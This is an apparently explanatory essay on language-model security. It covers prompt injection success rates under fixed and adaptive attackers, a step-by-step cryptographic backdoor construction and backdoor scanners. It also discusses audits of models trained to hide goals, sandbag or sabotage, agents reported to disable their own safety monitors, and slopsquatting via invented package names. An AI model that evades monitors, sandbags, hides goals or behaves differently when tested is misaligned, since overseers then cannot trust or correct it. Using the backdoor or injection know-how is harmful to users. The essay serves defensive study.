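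Anthropic reports that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.6% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. With 15 attempts, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without any filter designed for prompt injection, so these figures mostly measure the models themselves. Anthropic announced the successors to these models in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

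OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the October safety report on the models that paying and free ChatGPT users receive. According to *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, Sol resisted 97.13% of injections placed in outside material and Luna resisted 95.80%, so about one in 35 succeeded against Sol and one in 24 against Luna. On tests of whether a model gives priority to the right instructions when several conflict, Sol scored 99.99% and Luna 99.79%. Nobody can rank the two companies by these numbers, because their tests used different attacks.

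### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The success rate on a fixed set of attacks is an average. As with random tests, a low average does not rule out a single attack that works every time, and an attacker will use that one.

The attacks in a fixed set are also old. They were included because they worked on an earlier model, and developers have since had time to train against them or similar ones. Competition attacks tend to work best on the models contestants targeted, so Anthropic reported results only for models that had not been targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that nobody wrote any of the 1,804 attacks to target Fable 5.1.

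*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most of 12 published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models already score too well on common robustness tests for those tests to show further progress. OpenAI therefore trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to find new attacks. The October tests of Sol and Luna used GPT-Red, as did the training meant to make models more resistant, so their high scores may partly reflect practice against the same attacker.

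Anthropic uses an automated attacker called Shade, also from Gray Swan, which learns from its attempts. In the coding tests, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the original version on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new models. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the prompt injection filters switched off.

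| Test | Source of the attacks | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set from competitions | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Browser use | Found against Opus 4.7, then reused | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% |
| Computer use | Shade | 0.07% | 2.50% | 0.18% |
| Coding | Shade, original version | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% |
| Coding | Shade, stronger version | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% |

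Only 0.4% of the fixed attacks succeed against Opus 5, compared with 91% of those from the stronger Shade. The tasks differ between the rows, so the attacker does not explain every difference in the table. The last two rows, however, use the same coding scenarios, and the success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% when the attacker improved.

Every successful attack by the stronger Shade behind Fable 5.1's figure of 56.87% came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a separate filter that detects requests related to hacking and passes them to Opus 4.8. Dividing the successes by the requests passed on suggests that attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of them. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. But the filter decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so this test doesn't show how it would have handled the others.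 A safeguard against one kind of misuse had made another kind of attack easier, and Anthropic is working on how its filters interact.

Anthropic calls the conditions of this test highly permissive. Real attackers seldom know the exact system they are attacking, and repeated failures may give them away. The 57% rate is therefore a poor estimate of what happens to ordinary users, but better evidence of what a well-prepared attacker could achieve. The rate fell to 12.8% when Anthropic turned on a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

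### Can training or a new design restore the boundary?

David C may be right that no complete cure exists, but training has made a large difference. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was using a computer through its graphical interface. By September, the rate for Fable 5.1 on a similar test was 0.07%, or two successes in 2,800 attempts. The two tests may not have used the same attacks, but test design alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

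In the February results, none of 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding test succeeded, but the stronger Shade later did well against newer models in coding. Training lowers the success rate of attacks like those the developer has thought of, and a better attacker then finds others. Resistance can also lead to false alarms. 鲍 reports that OpenAI found its more capable models sometimes mistake an ordinary obstacle in a test for a prompt injection.

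Some researchers hope to build the separation into the network itself. One way would be to tag every token with its source, in a form that an attacker's text could not imitate, and have the network process trusted and untrusted tokens differently. This would give training a reliable signal, but the network would still have to learn from examples how to respond to the tag, so it would again learn a tendency rather than a strict rule. A design that blocked all influence from untrusted tokens would be secure, but it could not summarise an email. None of the results above isolates the effect of tagging tokens this way, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. David C has more confidence in ordinary code outside the model that restricts what the model can do.

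Even a perfect tag would show only who wrote a sentence, but whether the assistant should act on it depends on what the employee using the assistant meant. Databases don't have this problem, because the programmer of a website knows in advance that the blank in the query will hold a name and never a command. An employee, however, may tell the assistant to do whatever Maria asks in her last email, which makes her email an instruction but not the supplier's email beside it.

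## What is lost when nobody can read the model?

When engineers cannot test a program on every input, they can still read its code. The company in the running example can read the wrapper around its assistant, but not the model.

### Weights, outputs and explanations

People call models opaque for three reasons. The most basic is that nobody knows what the weights do. A single weight may help the model summarise contracts, recognise Portuguese and refuse a dangerous request.

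Engineers may also be unable to find out why a model produced a particular output. If the assistant mails a contract to a stranger, they can run the model again on the same text and record all of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. That record does little to explain the mistake, just as a list of every voltage in a laptop would do little to explain why a program crashed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the human brain, which is also hard to decode.

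Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can ask for an explanation afterwards. Anyone can read this text, but it may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect the computation that led to the answer. *Accountable partial understanding* warns that people may accept a plausible explanation in place of evidence.

An auditor choosing a base model mostly needs to understand its weights. An investigator needs to know what caused a particular output, and a supervisor watching an agent work usually has only its stated reasoning to judge it by.

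### What a defender gets from reading code

Suppose an ordinary script had leaked the company's contracts. The script sends out any file that an email requests, and its author forgot to make it check the sender's address. A reviewer could notice the missing check before anyone exploited it. After an attack, an investigator could find the fault from the logs and the code. The repair is one extra condition. Since nothing else changes, a few tests of that condition and a rerun of the old tests give good reason to trust the repair.

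If the model causes the leak, there is no missing line of code to find. Musser, Lohn and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) that a model's vulnerabilities generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers often can't predict them before training the model.

Investigators can partly trace the incident by deleting pieces of the input and running the model again. If the assistant stops mailing contracts once they remove the paragraph in white text, that paragraph set off the leak. They still won't know why the model followed it after ignoring a hundred similar ones, or which other paragraphs would cause the same leak. In October 2026, OpenAI could not yet satisfactorily explain why two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitors, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents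 disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

Repairing a model usually means training it further, which is imprecise. Suppose that engineers train the assistant on an example $a$, where the right response is to ignore the hidden paragraph. Write $L_a$ for the error on $a$ and $L_b$ for the error on any other input $b$. One training step on $a$ changes $L_b$ by roughly

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_a \cdot \nabla L_b$$

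Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and each $\nabla$ is a list of how fast the error on that input changes as each weight changes. The repair also reduces the error on $b$ if the two lists point in similar directions, and increases it if they point in opposite directions. The engineers want the repair to carry over to every disguised version of the attack and change nothing else, but they can only check inputs they have thought of. The retrained assistant might, for example, start to ignore Maria's email even when an employee has told it to do what Maria asks.

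Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can degrade performance on harmless inputs and may not be feasible. A fix for one organisation's fine-tuned version of a model may also fail on another's. They expect that developers who can't fully repair a model will be more likely to leave it in service with known vulnerabilities.

Confirming the repair is difficult too, because a model can pass the test while the fault remains. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to admit to these behaviours. The models confessed far less often, so a developer who checked for the fault by asking about it would have recorded an improvement, but all of them still showed the behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

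### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that faults can be planted in some models so that no realistic amount of effort will uncover them, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. The firm wants to sell customers the ability to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

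The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

1. The firm trains an honest classifier and generates a secret key and a public key.
2. It adds a part to the network that checks signatures with the public key. For some signature schemes this part needs only about four layers.
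3. The new part treats most of each application as a message and some low-order digits as a possible signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the new part overrides the honest classifier and approves the loan. Otherwise the honest answer stands.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find a single application that the two classifiers treat differently. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor *black-box undetectable*, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered classifier from the original just by submitting inputs and receiving outputs. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so someone with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor. Someone who opened the network might also notice the signature checker, which the construction does not disguise.

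The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who reads every weight. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The application $x$ is a list of numbers, and $h(x)$ is $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for rejection. The method draws each list $g_i$ and offset $b_i$ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights $w_i$.

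The dishonest firm chooses a secret list $k$, then draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an application shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the rejection becomes an approval.

To anyone without $k$, the lists look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart would solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as the lattice problems behind much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Unless somebody finds a fast way to solve those lattice problems, no efficient method will reveal whether there is a backdoor, even if the bank has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the firm used. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor *white-box undetectable*.

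The bank may not be able to erase the backdoor with more training. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a firm can rebuild any network so that its outputs stay the same and further training by the usual method never changes its weights. The signature backdoor can therefore survive such training. They left open how far the white-box backdoor can survive it.

### Why real backdoors may be easier to find

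The theorem proves that undetectable backdoors can exist, but it isn't evidence that attackers use them. Its white-box version covers networks with one hidden layer whose random first-layer weights never change, whereas developers of current models train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. Anyone who obtains an altered application and its original can also recover the white-box key $k$ by subtracting one from the other.

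The firm in the example also controls the whole training process. Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot hide a backdoor behind cryptography. Such an attacker labels the poisoned examples using a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and the backdoor works only if the victim's training program learns the rule from those labels. If it does, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too.

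Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers made from sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the sequence, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the secret involved all 16 positions, both had about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

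The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which are often the hardest thing to get. Kaneko found that an existing search method could supply good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, though the defender then needed more examples. At ten strings the method mostly failed. The proof also does not apply to attackers who write the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The publisher of a base model could in principle do this, but someone who plants text on a website for others to train on could not.

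### Scanning for backdoors

Practical scanners look for the traces that ordinary backdoors leave. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* has a suspect model generate text from an empty prompt, because models memorise some training examples and may repeat a poisoned one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have.

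Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 clean tests. Even at a rate of 5%, a company that screened 1,000 clean downloads would have about 50 false alarms to investigate.

Memorised text is also a weak clue when many different inputs can set off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated from an empty prompt had anything to do with the backdoor, though this test did not use the rest of Microsoft's scanner.

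Another approach examines how fine-tuning changed the weights. The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes in a suspect model with those in clean models. In one run it flagged all 50 backdoored models, but also two of six clean ones, which had merely been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six. The original test didn't reveal this problem because its clean models all came from a single training recipe. A company that downloads a model often won't know which recipe was used to train it.

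### Audits of models with planted faults

Scanners look for a known type of fault, whereas an auditor often doesn't know what might be wrong. Researchers test audits by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise, researchers gave a language model the goal of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, then trained it to keep that goal secret. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal.

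Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent later tested on the same model succeeded in 13% of attempts, using tools to chat with the model, search its training data and examine its activations. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%. These results may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic also used this model while developing them. Searching the training data and examining activations were crucial to success, but a company that downloads a base model rarely has its training data.

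The 2025 exercise included no harmless models, so it couldn't test for false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute that did include them. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly, because they missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. One team of auditors and five models can't establish a general success rate, but the result shows that an auditor's suspicion alone is weak evidence that a model is sandbagging.

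Anthropic's auditors did better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for a researcher, who correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Sabotage had been flagged in individual transcripts for all three, but that evidence was lost when the agent combined the transcripts.

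Sheshadri and colleagues ran the largest comparison of auditing tools on their 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses at each hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings for the audited model to continue, and did not examine the audited model's internals.

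Tools that read activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on the models trained more strongly against confessing. The investigator often saw a useful clue but failed to draw the right conclusion, so a more capable one might get more out of the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own, because fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of the model.

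### Turning activations into words

Some of the newest tools translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

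These descriptions helped Anthropic trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning a user whose first language was Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the output. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which they could then correct. Somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

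The descriptions can also be false. When the model reads about a historical dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that details repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They also tested whether the descriptions were connected to what the model did next. In one case, they changed the rabbit in a description of a planned rhyme to a mouse, converted the edited description back into an activation and put the change into the model. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

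AI auditors with this tool found the cause of the 2025 model's hidden goal more often than auditors with other tools, and could do so without the model's training data. Related tools, called activation oracles, answer questions about a model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that half of their free-form answers were too generic to check. In the paper's own tests, ranking answers by the oracle's confidence put a correct answer above a wrong one at least two times in three. That is accurate enough to help decide which answers to check first, but the answers still need checking.

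### How faithful is the stated reasoning?

Auditors would need these tools less if models' written reasoning reliably explained their actions. Sometimes the reasoning is very informative. While considering a request, one of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained wrote that its actual hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

In other cases the written reasoning leaves out something important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 treated a conversation as a test without writing this down. Nobody can check directly whether the tool's descriptions are right, so they compared how often the descriptions mentioned testing in different situations. The descriptions mentioned it more often in tests than in conversations with real users, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. We would expect this pattern if the tool were detecting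 something real that the written reasoning omitted. Such omissions matter for security because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test. The comparison doesn't show how often written reasoning is unfaithful, and a model could also omit one fact while reporting the rest accurately.

Training can make a model's reports of its own behavior less accurate, as when Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag does not need to work out a strategy in words, so it leaves no written reasoning for a monitor to catch.

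### Compiled programs, secrecy and behavioural tests

Much ordinary software is unreadable too, because companies usually buy programs in compiled form, as machine instructions without the source code. *Accountable partial understanding* describes how the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed four decades ago how to plant hidden behaviour in a compiler, the program that produces those instructions, where nobody would inspect it. But every machine instruction has a defined effect, so a patient analyst can isolate one function, work out what it does and replace it. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries concerned compiled code. Language models differ most from compiled programs in how hard it is to repair one part, because engineers can't yet isolate the part that determines whether a model follows instructions in an email.

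An attacker who has a model's weights, as with any open-weight model, can calculate which pixels to change without knowing what any weight does. Keeping the weights secret prevents the attacker from doing this directly. Some argue that opacity therefore hinders attackers too, but this protection comes from the weights being secret, not from their being hard to understand. A defender who wants to rule out every such attack would benefit far more than the attacker from understanding the weights.

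The most persuasive reply is that behavioural tests can replace some inspection. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison used only inputs and outputs. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagging model's full ability, so developers could remove the problem without understanding it or even knowing which models had it. Neither method would expose a backdoor triggered only by a valid digital signature. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of randomised smoothing, which neutralises the backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the added noise.

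## What changes when the same input gives different outputs?

Developers have to judge an opaque model by its behaviour, but a single run shows only one possible response. The company's assistant may ignore a hostile email once and follow its instructions the next time it receives the same email.

Randomness is easy to confuse with unpredictability and error. A system is random if the same input can lead to different outputs. It is unpredictable if nobody can predict what it will do with a new input, and it makes an error when its output is wrong. An image classifier usually gives the same picture the same label every time, so it is not random, but nobody can predict which tiny changes to the picture will make it give the wrong label. A model that always gives the same wrong date makes an error but is not random.

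### How sampling works

Before it produces a token, a language model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. Suppose the assistant has just read the hostile email, and only three tokens are possible next. One begins the summary for Maria (score 4), one begins a question to the employee (score 2), and one begins a call to the mail tool that forwards the contracts (score −2). At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 0.135, which add up to 62.1. Dividing each by the total gives the middle row of the table.

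| Temperature | Write the summary | Ask a question | Forward the contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a draw below 0.879 selects the summary, a draw from 0.879 up to 0.998 selects the question, and a higher draw selects forwarding the contracts. The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a sampled output is therefore repeatable if the seed, the model, its input and the details of the arithmetic stay the same.

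At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, the assistant would write the summary every time. But a low temperature makes mistakes rarer only while the correct action has the highest score. If the attacker found a wording that raised the score for forwarding the contracts from −2 to 5, greedy decoding would forward them every time, whereas sampling at a temperature of 1 would do so about 71% of the time.

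A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's answer. In an agent, it can change a tool call, which changes what the tool returns and what the agent does afterwards. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer support agent that might respond to the same message by asking a question, checking the account or passing the case to a human.

### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often produces different text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York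 City".

The differences start with rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. If it adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because rounding has erased the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A language model computes a score for each possible next token using an enormous number of additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the outputs then differ from that token on.

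The variation came from batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers had commonly blamed the parallel cores of graphics chips, which may finish their work in a different order each time. But Thinking Machines pointed out that a chip repeating the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same answer, and that the calculations in a language model rarely depend on which core finishes first.

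When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to complete 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request that needed repeatable output joined ten that did not, the server's output fell from 845 tokens a second to about 415. These slowdowns may be why companies mostly keep such modes for debugging. A later method, *CoRun* (2026), pads batches to controlled shapes instead of rewriting the routines, and produced 15% to 324% more output than the earlier approach.

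Caching, like batching, can make the same input give different outputs. An agent sends its whole transcript back to the model at every step, so servers usually keep the intermediate results for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of this cache on 80 tool-use tasks, with the temperature at zero and only one request running at a time. With the cache off, repeated runs in all ten configurations of models and software matched in every token and every recorded probability. Turning the cache on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks.

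The effect was larger when the model's weights had been compressed to fewer bits, which people often do to run models on their own machines. With one model, results changed on 37% of tasks at 16 bits per weight and 83% at four bits. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state, the results repeated exactly, so none of this variation was strictly random. The changes didn't make the model noticeably less accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, some answers became wrong and others became right.

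*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. Whether a model takes a harmful action that is about as likely as a harmless one may therefore depend on how busy the server is, but server load will hardly affect an action with a one-in-a-million probability.

### Many tries at a small chance

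Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each try and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability $1-p$, so all of $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success rises to about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and, by the rule of three, 95% after 3,000. A program can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. Blocking anyone who repeats a request would also hurt honest users. AI systems sometimes refuse harmless requests, which, as Rescorla notes, gives people a reason to try again.

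The formula can mislead when success rates differ between inputs. For example, two assistants might each face the same 1,000 hostile emails. Every email has a 0.1% chance of working against the first assistant, while one email always works against the second and the other 999 never do. A test that tries each email once has an expected success rate of 0.1% for both.

If an attacker picks one email at random and sends it 1,000 times, the attack has a 63% chance of working on the first assistant but only a 0.1% chance on the second. If the attacker sends each of the 1,000 emails once, the chance is still 63% for the first assistant but 100% for the second. The average rate therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps repeating one message and understates the danger from one who tries many different messages. For $n$ different inputs with success rates $p_1$ to $p_n$ and independent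 draws, the correct formula is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Anthropic reports that prompt injection attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. If each attempt were independent and had exactly a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1.5%. The reported figure may be lower because some of the tests resist attack however often the attacker tries. The gap may also come from rounding, since a true rate of 0.07% per attempt would produce both published figures.

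### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A model that answers millions of questions will receive many that no tester thought of. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the risk of unwanted behaviour at that scale from a much smaller test. They measured each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. Two questions can both produce a refusal in an ordinary test even if one has an elicitation probability of zero and the other 0.03%, and that difference helps in estimating the risk.

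The riskiest questions matter most. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one in $n$ questions reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, at least among the riskiest questions, $-\ln Q(n)$ tends to shrink by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Developers can measure that factor in a small test and extend the trend to larger $n$.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, $-\ln Q$ is 10 for the riskiest one in 100 and 8 for the riskiest one in 1,000. These correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.005% and 0.03%. If $-\ln Q$ keeps shrinking by the same factor of 0.8, it will be 6.4 for one in 10,000 and 5.12 for one in 100,000, which is a probability of 0.6%. The developers should then expect the worst of 100,000 questions to draw out a harmful answer about once in 170 tries, even if they never saw one in the test.

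Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a language model write questions designed to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of the questions and compared them with the results for up to 90,000. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, their estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The total risk could be high even when no single question had a high elicitation probability, as the formula with unequal rates implies.

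Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst question would draw a harmful answer more than half the time. The forecasts rely on only the ten riskiest questions in the test, so an unlucky sample can distort them. They also depend on people later asking the same kinds of question, which an attacker who adapts to the model will not do. The method is therefore better suited to estimating the risk from growing use than the risk from a determined attacker.

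### Tests, bug reports and logs

If a fault appears in 10% of runs, a test that runs each scenario once will miss it 90% of the time. Testers need 29 clean runs of a scenario before they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 10%. Repeating runs quickly becomes expensive when each one is a long task with many tool calls.

Randomness also makes bug reports harder to confirm. Suppose an employee reports that the assistant mailed out a contract, and the incoming email that caused this triggers a leak in 2% of runs. Engineers who rerun the request 50 times have a 36% chance of seeing no leak, and may conclude that the employee was mistaken. If they find the fault and retrain the model, 50 clean runs are weak evidence that the repair worked, because a useless repair would also pass 36% of the time. They need about 150 clean runs to reduce that chance to about 5%. An investigator who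 deletes pieces of the input to find the cause may need a similar number of runs for each piece.

Setting the temperature to zero helps, but replaying a recorded request may still give a different output. *Same Request, Different Answer* points out that the output can depend on the state of the server's cache, which isn't part of the request. Hydari and Iqbal add that an agent's output can also depend on the passages it retrieved, its memory, its list of tools and whatever the tools returned. To repeat the run, an investigator needs recordings of all of these, since fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page or database from changing.

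A company that rents a model from a provider may find that the model has changed. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* cites a test in which GPT-4 recognised prime numbers with 84% accuracy at first and only 51% three months later, while customers had no way to return to the earlier version. This is a change over time rather than randomness, but it causes the same problem for investigators. An old log can still show what the assistant did, but they can no longer find out whether it would have done the same without the hostile paragraph.

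### Package names that do not exist

Randomness might protect people from some of a model's errors, because a mistake that never happens twice is difficult to exploit. Research on invented software packages shows how much protection it gives. Programmers routinely install packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can publish. When a language model writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can collect such names, publish malicious code under one of them and wait for a model to recommend it to somebody else. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

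The attack works only if the same name appears twice, once when the attacker is looking and again when a victim asks for code. A name that appears in every run is certain to appear both times, but one that appears in one run out of ten has only a 1% chance of appearing in both of two given runs. The attacker can look many times, but a victim who asks once still has only a 10% chance of getting the less frequent name.

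In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models invent package names and how often those names recur. They took programming questions from Stack Overflow and had a language model write more from the descriptions of popular packages. They ran these prompts on 16 models to produce 576,000 code samples. They identified the packages each sample needed, partly by asking the model that wrote it, and looked for them in lists from the two registries.

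Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names, far too many for an attacker to register at random and expect a victim for each.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker can repeat a prompt to find the names that recur.

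Higher temperatures made the models invent more package names. At its highest setting, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of the names it gave. But restricting the models to their most probable tokens did not help, which suggested that many invented names are the models' most probable answers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested this on eight models writing Python. Switching from ordinary sampling to greedy decoding, which removes the random draw, lowered the share of invented package names from 24.7% to 19.3%, a drop of only about a fifth.

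Programmers do install such packages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison recounts how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts can include automated copying, so this figure doesn't show how many people followed a model's advice.

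Newer models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the prompts from the 2024 study on five models in April 2026 and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned were invented. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several providers. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the study did not measure how often a model invents the same name when given the same prompt again.

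Attackers have been slow to exploit this opportunity. Of 2,282 package names that the models invented, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers and defenders also register such names to block attackers. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### When noise protects a model

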